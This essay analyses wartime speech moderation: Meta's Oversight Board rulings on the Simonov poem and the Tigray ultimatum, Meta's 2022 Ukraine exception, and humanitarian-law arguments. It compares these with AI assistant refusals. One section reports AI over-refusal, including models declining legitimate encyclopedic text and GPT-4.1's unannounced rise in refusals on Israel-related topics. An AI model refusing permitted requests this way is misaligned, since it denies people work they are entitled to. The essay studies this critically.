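# Wartime Speech Moderation on Platforms and Its Lessons for AI Assistants

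## How rules for speech about war are made, on platforms and in AI assistants

Content moderation means deciding which posts a platform keeps, removes, labels, demotes or restricts. In wartime it covers material that few rule-writers had in mind, such as appeals to kill an invading army, speeches by armed groups that govern territory, and photographs of the dead. Social media companies have had to judge much of this material since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and an independent body, the Oversight Board, has publicly reviewed some of Meta's decisions. AI assistants, which write text on request, are now asked about the same wars. Their developers also need rules, but these take a different form and apply at a different point.

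In April 2022 a Facebook user in Latvia posted a photograph of a body lying in a street in Bucha, Ukraine. The accompanying Russian text argued that the Russian army had become fascist and ended with lines from "Kill him!", which the Soviet poet Konstantin Simonov wrote against the German invaders in the Second World War. According to the Oversight Board's ruling, *Russian poem* (2022), another user reported the post, a human reviewer removed it as hate speech, and a second reviewer upheld the removal on appeal. When the Board took up the case, Meta restored the post, which it describes in *Photo with World War II era poem* as removed in error. Meta put a warning screen over the photograph 23 days later. The Board overturned both the removal and the screen.

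Suppose the same person had asked an AI assistant for a new poem in Simonov's manner about the soldiers in Bucha. There is no post yet and nobody has complained. Within seconds, the model writes the poem, writes a tamer one or declines. No human moderator takes part at that moment, as Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) note in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. The developer made most of the judgments behind the answer beforehand, for a whole class of requests.

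### How a platform reaches a decision

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes its rules as Community Standards, four of which recur in the wartime cases. Violence and Incitement bans threats and calls for serious violence. Hate Speech, since renamed Hateful Conduct, bans attacks on people for characteristics such as nationality. Violent and Graphic Content governs images of death and injury. Dangerous Organizations and Individuals bans support for a designated organization, meaning a group that a government or the platform has listed as terrorist or otherwise dangerous. Such support includes "channeling", Meta's term for passing on the group's own communications without condemning them, discussing them neutrally or reporting on them as news.

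Reviewers also work from longer, confidential guidance that can differ widely from the public rules. The public rule on designated organizations named three kinds of permitted discussion. According to the Oversight Board's *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025), the internal list had twelve, including ceasefires, disaster relief and satire. In the poem case, the guidance allowed a "neutral reference to a potential outcome" of violence, which users could not have learned from the published standard. The Oversight Board held that clarity should prevail because people who do not know what is allowed may avoid discussing a war at all. It accepted the risk that detailed rules help people evade them, which is the usual defence of secrecy.

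Most posts go first to classifiers, programs that sort posts by patterns learned from earlier examples. A classifier leaves a post up, takes it down or sends it to a reviewer. By the time the Oversight Board published *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024), machines made most moderation decisions. They work quickly, and one of the Syrian posts was removed automatically within minutes. But they are prone to miss words or circumstances that change a post's meaning. In a peacetime example from the Board, a nudity classifier removed a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms, although the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image. Posts that quote threats or document atrocities can be misread in the same way, and the classifier may also perform poorly in the language they use.

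Meta is shifting content review from people to AI. Its undated page *Detecting violations* reports over 15,000 reviewers working in more than 80 languages. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI in enforcement over the next few years, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would rely less on contracted moderators. By June, AI did half of Meta's content review, according to an Axios report cited by Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. Meta wanted AI to do more than 90% of the review for some formats by the end of the year, according to Financial Times reporting cited in The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

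How well this works is in dispute. Meta employees told the Guardian that the new systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they should leave up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarizes their account and includes Meta's reply that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10 percent more violations. These accounts could both be true, because an average across all violating content can improve while decisions about one war, in one less widely spoken language, get worse. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced new research meant to guide companies in using language models for this work.

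In escalation, an internal team responsible for the policy takes over a case from ordinary reviewers. Meta did not escalate the poem post until the Board intervened, so until then two reviewers working quickly had made Meta's final decision on a literary quotation. A user who disagrees with a decision can appeal to Meta and then to the Board.

### Measures short of removal

Meta groups its measures as remove, reduce and inform. A warning screen covers an image until the viewer chooses to see it. A label leaves the post visible and adds information, for instance that someone has altered a video. Demotion keeps a post or page online but shows it to fewer people. The Oversight Board favours labels when content does harm by misleading viewers, because labels are less intrusive than removal. It does not consider labels sufficient when the harm comes from people seeing the content at all, as with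 sexual deepfakes.

Other penalties apply to the account. A strike records a violation, and a severe strike can lead to feature limits, such as a bar on live video. The most severe penalty is disabling the account. Meta applied all of these penalties in a case that the Oversight Board announced on 2 December 2026. According to *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), two users reported an Instagram account whose profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement. After human review, Meta removed the picture, applied a severe strike and a feature limit, and disabled the account, which had posted nothing else. Meta would have removed the same picture from an ordinary post as a violation, but because it was the profile picture, Meta also treated it as a statement of the account's identity and purpose.

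Meta can also make exceptions to its rules or change them temporarily. Under its newsworthiness allowance, it leaves up content that breaks a rule when public interest outweighs the risk of harm. Only the content policy team can grant an allowance, when a case is escalated to it, and it seldom does. The Oversight Board counted 32 between June 2023 and June 2024. Under its Crisis Policy Protocol, Meta can temporarily change its rules and enforcement during a crisis it has designated. In December 2024, it used the protocol to begin removing calls for civilians to take up arms in Syria.

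### The Oversight Board

The Oversight Board had 20 members in July 2026. Meta funds it through a trust. Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), the grant is irrevocable and Meta selects the trustees, who formally appoint the Board's members. The trustees may remove a member for breaching the code of conduct but never for a decision about content. These rules limit Meta's influence over particular rulings, but the Board still depends on Meta financially, because Meta decides on future funding after reading the trust's annual reports.

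A case can reach the Oversight Board when a user has exhausted Meta's appeals or when Meta refers a decision it finds significant and difficult. The Board chooses which cases to hear. A panel of five members, including at least one from the region the content mainly affects, drafts a decision, and the full Board reviews it. The Board aims to complete a case within 90 days of announcing it, or within 30 days under expedited review.

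Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's ruling on a post within seven days unless doing so would break the law, and it must check whether it can treat identical posts in a parallel context the same way. The Board's policy recommendations are not binding. Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days but can decline them, as it did with the recommendation to publish its full list of designated organizations.

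The Board's process is slow for people living through a war, so its decisions matter chiefly as precedents for the next conflict. The poem post went up in April 2022, and the Board ruled on it that November. The Syrian posts date from the last days of the Assad regime in late 2024, and the Board ruled on them in October 2025.

### The human rights tests

Human rights treaties bind states, so they do not bind Meta. But in a 2021 policy, Meta committed itself to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary framework that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, companies should respect human rights and deal with the harm they are involved in. The argument for holding a platform to them rests on its influence, because a company that controls what millions of people can read in a war faces the questions about free expression that a government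 would face, even without a government's legal duties.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) extends the argument to companies that build AI models. It relies on Guiding Principle 19, on harm linked to a company through its business relationships, and Guiding Principle 23, on conflicts between local demands and international rights. But the Board observed that it is unclear what principles these companies apply. So far, the Guiding Principles are mostly a standard that outsiders use to criticize them.

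In its rulings the Board borrows the three-part test that states must meet under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights:

- *Legality*: the rule must be clear and accessible enough for people to adjust their conduct to it.
- *Legitimate aim*: the restriction must serve a recognized purpose, such as protecting the rights of others.
- *Necessity and proportionality*: the restriction must be able to achieve its purpose, be the least intrusive means of doing so, and cost no more in expression than the purpose is worth.

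In the poem case, the Board was concerned about legality because Meta had kept relevant exceptions in its internal guidance. It accepted protecting Russians from hatred as a legitimate aim, but not shielding soldiers from accusations about their conduct in war. It found removal unnecessary because the post was unlikely to lead to harm.

The Board estimates that likelihood using the Rabat Plan of Action, a UN document on incitement to national, racial or religious hatred. It applies the plan's six factors by analogy, since they were not written for the law of war. The table lists them alongside the facts of the poem case. In its ruling, the Board focused on context, intent, tone and how much similar material was already circulating.

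| Rabat factor | Question about a wartime post | Facts in the poem case |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What is happening where people will read it? | An ongoing invasion, soon after the killings in Bucha |
| Speaker | What authority does the person have over the audience? | A private user who described themselves as a journalist |
| Intent | Does the person want violence, or to report or warn of it? | To raise awareness of the war and its consequences |
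| Content and form | How direct is the call? | A quoted poem in a reflective text |
| Reach | How many people saw it? | About 20,000 views and 100 shares |
| Likelihood of harm | Would violence probably follow, and soon? | Unlikely, in the Board's judgment |

### Combatants, civilians and prisoners

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, permits some killing, which sets wartime speech apart from most other speech about violence. Combatants, the members of the armed forces who are fighting, are lawful targets. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who have surrendered, are held prisoner or are too badly wounded to fight are protected too. These rules apply equally to the invader and the invaded. The UN Charter separately governs whether a country may go to war at all.

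"Shoot the soldiers attacking the town" and "shoot the soldiers we captured" therefore urge very different things, though a threat classifier could score them alike. In the poem case, the Oversight Board noted that speech urging lawful violence raises separate considerations, and it asked Meta to consider unlawful invasions. Three years later, in the Syrian case, the Board found that Meta's rules on violence and on designated organizations still did not address IHL.

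### How an assistant comes to refuse

An AI assistant runs on a large language model, which learns to produce text from a vast body of existing text. In its 2026 study, the Oversight Board lists several stages at which the developer can influence what the model will write. The developer selects and filters the training data. After this first training, the developer trains the model further with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others. The model can learn to decline certain requests at this stage. Written principles and a usage policy, the company's published rules on what people may use its models for, guide these choices.

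Further controls apply when someone uses the finished model. System instructions are text that the model receives before the user's request, and users usually can't see them. A news organization might use them to tell an assistant to describe war footage plainly, while the maker of a homework app might tell it not to. Separate filters can also check the request or the answer and block it, whatever the model would have done.

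A person who asks for a poem and does not get one cannot tell which of these controls was responsible. In its own tests, the Board switched off the extra filters that the cloud providers offered so that it measured the models themselves, but it still could not separate the influence of training data from that of a deliberate restriction. The reasons a model gives for declining do not reliably explain why it declined. A restriction from a model's training can also affect the many products that run on it, and the businesses that build those products may find it hard to undo.

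A refusal here means a model's failure to do the task asked, whether by saying no, answering a different question or leaving out the substance. When asked for a poem urging soldiers to kill their prisoners, a model that replies "I can't help with that" has refused, and so has one that writes about the sadness of war instead. The Board similarly counted a satirical poem with no criticism of its target as a refusal. Refusing to write the poem about prisoners is easy to defend, since the killing it urges would be a war crime.

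Over-refusal is the refusal of a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Dai and colleagues built a system to track it over time. Every two weeks, they asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues, reasoning that models should have little cause to object to encyclopedic prose. Refusal rates were low overall, from 1.2% to 3.9% depending on the model, but GPT-4.1's refusals of Israel-related text rose substantially in August 2025. They suggest the rise may be connected with concern over the war in Gaza but could not establish this. They list it among changes that OpenAI had not announced. OpenAI's newer GPT-5 refused less across almost all topics.

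## Calls for violence against soldiers: Ukraine and Tigray

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, a Ukrainian who wrote "death to the Russian invaders" on Facebook was breaking Meta's rules. Meta's Violence and Incitement policy banned calls to kill, and its internal guidance on hate speech gave groups defined by both nationality and profession, such as "Russian soldiers", much of the protection it gave nationalities. Strict enforcement would have required Meta to delete what much of an invaded country was saying. Meta instead made a temporary exception, which the public learned about from a leak.

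### The exception of March 2022

On 10 March, Reuters reported on internal emails from Meta to its moderators. A version of the report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn quotes them at length. Meta was making a "spirit-of-the-policy allowance" for the most serious class of violent speech, which moderators would normally remove as hate speech. Users could now call for violence against Russian soldiers, except prisoners of war. They could also call for violence against "Russians" if the post was clearly about the invasion, for instance by mentioning self-defence. Meta explained that people were using "Russian soldiers" to mean the Russian military. It still prohibited other attacks on Russians.

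Meta changed its rules on violence and incitement to let users call for the death of Vladimir Putin or the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, unless the post named other targets or contained two indicators of credibility, such as a place and a method. A post saying only "Death to Putin" could therefore stay up. Reuters described this standard only for calls to kill the two leaders. Meta also let users praise the Azov Regiment, a Ukrainian National Guard unit with a far-right history, for its part in defending Ukraine, though it normally banned such praise.

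The early Reuters text in The National's *Facebook will temporarily allow posts calling for violence against Russians* listed nine countries where the changes applied: Ukraine, Russia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia, Hungary and Romania. Later versions added Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia. A Russian in Moscow who opposed the war could therefore also wish death on the invaders, but the changes described in the emails did not allow anyone to wish death on Ukrainian soldiers.

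Meta confirmed the policy the same day. Its spokesperson, quoted in Axios' *Facebook, Instagram loosen some hate speech restrictions amid Russian invasion* (2022), said the company still would not allow "credible calls for violence against Russian civilians". By then the first Reuters headline was spreading. It used the phrase "calls for violence against Russians", which Reuters later changed to "invading Russians", according to CJR's *War in Ukraine is the latest platform moderation challenge* (2022). Emerson Brooking, who studies social media in war at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, blames the headline for much of the reaction that followed. Brooking writes in *Meta Meets the Reality of War* (2022) that a tweet carrying it was shared over 20,000 times, and some users accused Meta of abetting genocide. The headline left out the context, but the guidance had also used the word "Russians",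 and moderators had to decide from a few lines of text whether a writer meant the Russian army or Russians in general.

On Friday 11 March, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended the exception as protecting speech in self-defence against a military invasion and said it applied only in Ukraine. That day Russia opened a criminal case against Meta, prosecutors asked for the company to be declared extremist, and the media regulator, Roskomnadzor, announced it would block Instagram from 14 March. It had already blocked Facebook on 4 March. Roughly 60 million Russians, about 40 percent of the country, had Instagram accounts, and many used them for entertainment. Brooking argues that an unprovoked block might have enraged them and that the leak let the government present censorship as protection.

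On Sunday 13 March, Clegg narrowed the guidance again in an internal post. Moderators were never to read it as condoning violence against Russians in general, and Meta would not allow calls for the death of a head of state, according to the Reuters report in Al Arabiya's *Meta narrows guidance to restrict calls for assassination* (2022). A Meta spokesperson told CNN that the ban on calls for assassination applied worldwide, as Fung reported in *Meta says it doesn’t allow calls for assassinating heads of state*. Three days after the leak, Meta had withdrawn the permission concerning Putin and Lukashenko, and the guidance no longer applied in eleven of the twelve countries. People in Ukraine could still call for violence against the invading forces, but not against prisoners.

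Narrowing the exception did not help Meta in court. On 21 March the Tverskoy District Court in Moscow banned Facebook and Instagram under Russia's extremism law. Fortune's *Russia bans Facebook and Instagram under ‘extremism’ law* (2022) described this as the first use of the law against a foreign technology company. Meta argued that it had adjusted its policy to cover only calls for violence against the Russian military. According to Richter's *Court decision on "extremism" of Facebook and Instagram* (2022), the court dismissed this as "declaratory". The court spared WhatsApp because, it said, the app had no means of public dissemination. Its reasons for the ban also included Meta's treatment of Russian state media, earlier fines and "false information" about the war. Several of these grievances were older than the exception, so Russia might well have banned the platforms without it.

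### The advice Meta asked for and then withdrew

In March, Meta asked the Oversight Board for a policy advisory opinion, which is general, non-binding guidance. It withdrew the request in late April, and both announced the withdrawal on 11 May. According to Axios' *Facebook withdraws guidance request for Ukraine war content policies* (2022), Meta had never revoked such a request before. Meta cited "ongoing safety and security concerns" but did not specify them. In its reply, *Protecting Freedom of Expression and Human Rights in Ukraine and Russia*, the Oversight Board said it understood the concerns but was disappointed, and that Meta still had to deal with the questions it had raised.

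People familiar with the matter gave a fuller explanation to the technology newsletter Platformer. Russia's accusation of extremism had put hundreds of Meta employees at risk of prison. Meta had since moved its staff out of Russia, but their relatives remained. *How Facebook undercut the Oversight Board* reports that Meta's lawyers and security teams feared Russian officials would treat anything the Board wrote as Meta's own words and use it against those families. Platformer took the danger seriously but pointed out that Russian agents had been threatening employees of other technology companies since the previous autumn, so Meta could have foreseen the danger before asking the Board.

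The withdrawal also ended the Board's best chance to assess the exception directly. After that, it could address the subject only by ruling on individual posts. It did so twice in the autumn of 2022, once on a quoted poem and once on an official ultimatum.

### The Simonov poem

Meta's ordinary rules applied to the Latvian user's April 2022 post about Bucha. Latvia had been on the leaked list of countries, but Clegg had since limited the exception to Ukraine, and Meta told the Oversight Board that none of its special measures for the war had affected the case.

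The text opens with "they wanted to repeat and repeated", a play on "we can repeat", a Russian slogan about the 1945 victory. It refers to crimes that Soviet soldiers allegedly committed in Germany and people excused as revenge. It accuses the Russian army of rape, torture and murder around Kyiv. Because of Bucha, it predicts, Ukrainians will wish to "repeat" in their turn and will have the means to do it. It then quotes lines by Simonov, including "kill at least one of them as soon as you can".

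The Board examined the post under the Hate Speech standard, which Meta had used to remove it. Meta's guidance distinguishes a claim that a nationality is criminal by nature from a "qualified behavioral statement" about what some of its members did. Meta now argued that the post attacked the army, an institution, rather than soldiers, who are people. The Board rejected this argument because the user wrote "army" and "soldiers" interchangeably. It still agreed that the post did not violate the standard, because the user described specific acts in a specific war and singled out Russian soldiers for their role as combatants, not for their nationality. The Board reached this result by interpreting the ordinary rule, whereas in March Meta had needed an exception to allow open calls to violence.

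Under Violence and Incitement, the prediction that Ukrainians would "repeat" counted as a permitted "neutral reference to a potential outcome". Simonov's poem was harder to assess. Meta pointed out that he was writing about Nazis, a designated group against which its rules let users advocate violence. The Board called this unrealistic because the whole post compares Russian soldiers with those Nazis, so some readers could take "kill him" as advice about Russians in Ukraine. The Board still cleared the post because it found that the main meaning was a warning about a cycle of revenge.

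The Board split over whether the photograph needed a warning screen under Meta's Violent and Graphic Content policy. Meta's guidance calls for a screen when an image shows a violent death, and lists signs such as blood, wounds or a body pulled from debris. The man in the photograph lies face down beside a bicycle, with no visible wound. Meta had confirmed that someone shot him, but an ordinary moderator would not have known that. The majority held that without a visible sign of violence, the screen was unjustified and restricted expression. A minority considered the war and the debris in the street enough. In its view, Meta could be cautious out of respect for the dead and because such images affect many viewers. The majority's reading is easier to apply consistently, but it means that an image may go without a screen even when the person in it is known to have died violently.

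This decision is narrow because the Board protected a post that quotes a call to kill and did not have to decide whether a plain call to kill Russian soldiers should stay up. The Board also asked Meta to publish the exceptions for neutral references and for raising awareness of threats. Meta's *Violence and incitement* page now allows threats that users share to condemn them or raise awareness, but the words "neutral reference" do not appear there.

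### The Tigray ultimatum

Ethiopia's federal government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the ruling party in the northern region of Tigray, had been at war since November 2020. On 2 November 2021, with Tigrayan forces moving towards the capital, the government declared a state of emergency and called on civilians to take up arms. On 5 November the Tigray regional government's communications ministry used its verified Facebook page to urge the national army to "turn its gun towards the fascist Abiy Ahmed group", meaning the prime minister and those around him. The ministry told soldiers to surrender if they wanted to live and said the army's fate would be death if it refused.

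Meta's reviewers and its experts disagreed about this post. According to the Oversight Board's *Tigray Communication Affairs Bureau* (2022), ten users reported it and automated systems flagged it, but two Amharic-speaking reviewers found no violation. Meta had just convened a temporary group of specialists for Ethiopia, called an Integrity Product Operations Center, which sent the post for expert review. Meta removed it after about two days as a statement of intent to commit serious violence. Although the post was official speech by a regional government, Meta did not consider a newsworthiness allowance because that allowance does not cover content that could contribute to physical harm.

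Meta referred the case to the Oversight Board, which upheld the removal in October 2022. The Board criticized the two-day delay as considerable during a war and said that a temporary group might not replace a permanent one. Meta was launching a permanent crisis coordination team by the time the Board published *Hotel in Ethiopia* (2024), about another mistake over a call for violence in an armed conflict.

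The table applies the Rabat factors to both posts, following the Board's reasoning in each case.

| Rabat factor | Simonov poem | Tigray ultimatum |
|---|---|---|
| Context | An invasion that the UN General Assembly had declared unlawful | An escalating civil war with atrocities by all parties |
| Speaker | A private user in Latvia | A ministry of a warring party, with authority to direct its forces |
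| Intent | To warn of a cycle of revenge | To call for killing soldiers who do not surrender, and perhaps more |
| Content and form | A literary quotation closing a reflective text | A direct ultimatum to an army |
| Reach | About 20,000 views | More than 300,000 views, on a page with some 260,000 followers |
| Likelihood of harm | Unlikely | High, with Tigrayan forces advancing and civilians called to arms |

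Ranking the two posts by wording alone would probably have put them in the wrong order. "Kill him! Kill him! Kill!" is more violent than anything in the ministry's statement, which even offers its readers a way to survive. The posts differ mostly in who was speaking and what that speaker could bring about. Soldiers had reason to take the ministry's statement as describing what Tigrayan forces would do, while the user in Latvia had no one under their command.

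The Board's estimate of likely harm is still open to question. Tigrayan forces were already fighting, and their commanders did not need Facebook to give orders. The post would more plausibly have influenced federal troops, since it was in Amharic, the federal government's working language, and asked them to turn on their own leaders. The Board noted that readers could take it as advocating attacks on political leaders, including those not taking part in the fighting. That appeal makes the removal easier to defend than the threat against soldiers does, because IHL does not make people lawful targets merely for belonging to a political camp.

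### The argument from lawful violence

The ultimatum to the soldiers, taken by itself, raises the question that the poem let the Board avoid. When the Oversight Board invited comments on the Tigray case, it asked whether Meta should allow threats or incitement if IHL permits the acts in question. The ruling did not answer. It recorded only that some members thought IHL should inform moderation in conflict zones. Six weeks later, in the poem case, the Board set speech urging lawful violence apart for separate examination but did not carry the examination out. The full argument runs as follows:

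1. Rules against incitement exist to prevent the acts that people incite. Urging murder is wrong because murder is wrong.
2. In a war between states, IHL permits soldiers to attack enemy soldiers who are still fighting.
3. A call for soldiers to make such an attack therefore urges no crime.
4. Under the three-part test, protecting the rights of others cannot justify removing the call, because soldiers in combat have no right that the enemy refrain from attacking them.
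5. A platform that removes the call therefore needs another reason, such as a danger to people whom IHL protects.

The argument removes the most obvious reason for taking down such calls, but other reasons remain. A company might reasonably not want its product used to encourage killing of any kind, just as a newspaper can turn away a recruiting advertisement for a lawful war. The argument also concerns soldiers, whereas anyone can read a Facebook post that says "kill the invaders". A civilian who acts on it loses protection from attack while fighting and may face prosecution afterwards, since only combatants have the legal privilege to fight.

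Meta's current rules partly follow this reasoning. They ban admissions of serious violence, except for violence by military personnel, so a soldier may post about having killed an enemy. They also allow certain threats against terrorist groups. But they protect "everyone" from threats that could lead to death and list no exception for soldiers in a lawful war, so as written they bar a supporter from calling for such an attack.

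#### Civilians nearby

The word "Russians" was the weakest part of the March guidance. It reflected how people under bombardment write, but ethnic Russians live across Eastern Europe, and Brooking notes that they had reason to fear becoming scapegoats. A Russian-speaking family in Riga may feel threatened by a call that a reader in Kharkiv takes to be about tank crews. Limiting the exception to Ukraine reduced this risk, and limiting it to soldiers would have reduced it further.

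Civilians may also be close to a lawful target. IHL forbids attacks that do not distinguish between soldiers and civilians or that would do excessive harm to civilians. "Shell the barracks" and "shell the village where they sleep" are both aimed at soldiers, but the village is also full of civilians. Most posts are too vague for anyone to judge whether the attack would be lawful. Detail can help a lawyer decide, but moderators treat a named place and method as signs of a credible threat. The moderators' approach is safer for posts by ordinary users, because a vigilante might act on a targeting suggestion on Facebook that an army would not need.

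#### Disputed aggression

Clegg justified the exception by appealing to self-defence rather than to the equal rules of combat. An exception for people resisting an unlawful invasion requires the company to decide who the invader is. In this case, the UN General Assembly had already called the invasion unlawful on 2 March 2022, eight days before the leak. Few wars bring such a clear judgment so early, and governments that start wars commonly claim to be defending themselves.

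Will Duffield, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, finds Clegg's justification compelling for Ukraine but hard to apply elsewhere. He asks readers to imagine which policies American platforms would have adopted during the 2003 US invasion of Iraq. Backing the side with the just cause will also probably lead the other state to block the platform. The platform's rules can then no longer influence that state's soldiers, and the state's citizens lose access to opposing views.

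#### Civil wars

In Ethiopia, even the speaker's status was in dispute. The Oversight Board's *Public Comment Appendix for Tigray Communication Affairs Bureau* includes two opposing comments. Tes Gebrezghi, writing for Ethiopian Canadians for Peace, saw nothing wrong with the ultimatum, arguing that any soldier in a war can surrender or risk dying and that the ministry was urging soldiers to save themselves. An anonymous commenter argued that an illegal insurgent movement, which parliament had declared terrorist, had no standing to threaten a national army and was calling for sedition.

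International humanitarian law binds both sides in a civil war and protects prisoners and civilians from both. But it does not give rebels the legal privilege to fight that soldiers have in a war between states, so a government can prosecute rebels for taking up arms. The argument's premise that attacking soldiers is no crime therefore holds for the Ukrainian army but not, under Ethiopian law, for the Tigray People's Liberation Front. A platform that adopted the argument without adjusting it would favour governments in every civil war, including governments that massacre their own citizens.

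Gebrezghi's reading also depends on surrender having been a real option. A joint investigation by the UN human rights office and Ethiopia's human rights commission had documented executions of captured fighters, along with torture by both federal and Tigrayan forces, so a federal soldier could not be sure that surrendering would save his life.

#### Other wars

Samson Esayas, a law scholar at BI Norwegian Business School, complained most directly of unequal treatment, noting that Meta let users call for violence against Russian soldiers but removed a post urging an army to turn its guns on a prime minister who was also its commander-in-chief. The Board agreed that Meta's approach suggested inconsistency, at a time when the Council on Foreign Relations counted some 27 armed conflicts. A report collected in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook accused of "double standard"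 & biased content moderation policies* (2022) made the same complaint about Palestine and Syria. Human Rights Watch's *Russia, Ukraine, and Social Media and Messaging Apps* (2022) found that companies had taken similar measures in other crises, but more narrowly and after more sustained pressure.

The comparison with Ethiopia is imperfect. Meta removed the Tigrayan post four months before it made the Ukraine exception, and the post was an official ultimatum, not a private user's expression of anger. From 13 March 2022, Meta's rules also prohibited Ukrainian calls to kill Putin. A stronger complaint is that Meta never made an exception for ordinary Tigrayans, whose region had been cut off from communications for more than a year.

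Brooking, however, offers evidence that the leaked guidance wrote down what Meta already tolerated. Meta does not appear to have removed the many calls for violence against the Taliban in 2021, or against Islamic State during the battle for Mosul in 2017. In the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, users on both sides glorified violence against the other's army, and Meta stepped in only when content dehumanized a whole people. But Meta's rules already allow some threats against listed groups such as the Taliban and Islamic State, so the war between Armenia and Azerbaijan is his only close parallel. Unwritten tolerance also protects users less than a written rule, because a moderator can end it at any time and users have nothing to cite on appeal.

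### Laws of war for platforms, and the case for the exception

Duffield proposes that platforms adopt their own "laws of war", which would hold all combatants to the same standards of conduct regardless of whose cause is just. Platforms would remove calls to kill civilians, take hostages or mutilate the dead, as well as threats to give "no quarter", which means killing those who surrender. They would leave up ordinary calls to fight the enemy, whichever side they came from. He praises one such rule in Meta's guidance, which did not allow violent speech about prisoners, but criticizes the rest for allowing it about only one army. He does not want platforms to copy the actual laws of war mechanically. For instance, he doubts that the ban on exposing prisoners to public curiosity suits online images.

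Duffield begins by observing that a rule against "harm" makes little sense in a war, where both sides intend harm and believe it prevents something worse. Early in the invasion, the crowdfunding site Patreon removed the page of Come Back Alive, a Ukrainian charity that buys protective equipment and ammunition for soldiers, because Patreon bans fundraising for anything harmful or illegal. He argues that the removal likely left Russian forces able to do more harm.

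He also suggests that platform rules can influence armies. On 2 March 2022 Ukraine's special forces announced on a Facebook page that they would take no more Russian artillerymen captive, then quickly edited out the threat. The next day they showed a captured artilleryman on the page and wrote that the Geneva Convention now protected him. This evidence is thin because Reuters did not reveal Meta's guidance until a week later, and a commander or a military lawyer could have ordered the edit. Still, a no-quarter threat is meant to frighten the enemy, so keeping it from an audience makes it less useful even if conduct on the battlefield doesn't change.

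Brooking defends the exception by arguing that without it, moderators would have spent the invasion removing Ukrainians' expressions of fury at Russia and pride in their own army's successes. The volume would have forced Meta to automate removals, and the software would also have caught much ordinary talk about the war. Ukrainians could hardly have discussed current events at a time when Russia was trying to suppress news of the invasion. This is a strong argument for allowing rage against soldiers, but a weaker one for allowing calls for Putin's death, a permission Meta withdrew within days.

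Brooking is equally skeptical of the narrowed version. Under it, a woman in Ukraine whose family had been killed could call for vengeance on the Russian military, but if she wrote the same words from a refugee camp in Poland, Meta might remove them or ban her account. He concludes that no wartime policy can be nuanced enough, because platforms moderate against violence and hatred, and wars consist of both. Duffield's approach would at least treat the refugee better, because it depends on what she urges, regardless of where she is.

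The Tigray post is a harder test for Duffield's rule. An army that promises death to those who fight on and life to those who surrender is offering quarter, so a strict version of the rule might have left the ultimatum up, at least without the passage about the prime minister's group. The Board's two rulings suggest a further step that neither Duffield nor the Board states. A platform could remove calls for war crimes whoever makes them, and judge calls for lawful violence by the Rabat factors. The poem would then stay up, but the ministry's ultimatum would come down because the ministry has power over events. A private Ukrainian could also write "death to the invaders" from Kyiv or Poland.

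Equal treatment would also let a private Russian citizen write "death to the Ukrainian army", and many people would find it repellent for a platform to treat that post like its Ukrainian counterpart. International humanitarian law raises the same discomfort because it protects prisoners whichever side has the better cause. If protection depended on the cause, it would soon protect nobody, since each side believes its own is better. The case for equal treatment is weaker for speech than for prisoners, since deleting a post does much less harm than killing a captive. But a company that moderates dozens of wars at once is poorly placed to judge who has the better cause in each.

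Meta has not settled on an approach. The Board later asked the company to report on whether its rules on violence and on dangerous organizations should take account of IHL. According to Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* page, the company replied on 2 December 2025, and the recommendation's status is "Implementing in Part". The work was still in progress in June 2026.

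## Speeches by designated armed groups: Syria

On 27 November 2024, Syria's main rebel group, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), began an offensive that overthrew President Bashar al-Assad within twelve days. Syrians who wanted to know where the Islamist group's fighters were heading from their stronghold in Idlib, in the north-west, had good reason to listen to its commanders. But Meta designated HTS a terrorist organization and did not allow it to have a Facebook page, whereas the Tigrayan ministry had posted its own ultimatum on its page three years earlier. When two users in Syria reposted speeches by HTS leaders, Meta removed the posts within minutes.

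### Who is on the list

Meta sorts the groups and people it designates into two tiers. Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* places those with the most direct ties to offline harm in Tier 1. The tiers differ most in how Meta treats other people's posts about a group.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Terrorist, hate and criminal organizations, including those on certain US government lists | Armed groups that fight soldiers without intentionally targeting civilians, and groups preparing or advocating violence |
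| The group's own accounts | Banned | Banned |
| Glorifying its violence | Banned | Banned |
| Giving it money, goods or recruits | Banned | Banned |
| Channeling its statements | Banned | No ban |
| References with unclear intent | Meta may remove them | No ban |

A user may therefore repost a speech by Tier 2 rebels without comment if the speech breaks no other rule. The distinction between the tiers resembles the one in international humanitarian law between attacking soldiers and attacking civilians. Meta told the Oversight Board that when designating armed groups, it considers how far they respect that principle. But Tier 1 also includes every group the US government has designated as a foreign terrorist organization or a "specially designated global terrorist", regardless of whom the group attacks.

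Meta's own definitions of a terrorist organization and a violent armed group cover only non-state actors. A national army that massacres civilians meets neither definition, but it can still enter Meta's list through a US designation, as Iran's Revolutionary Guards could after the United States designated them in 2019.

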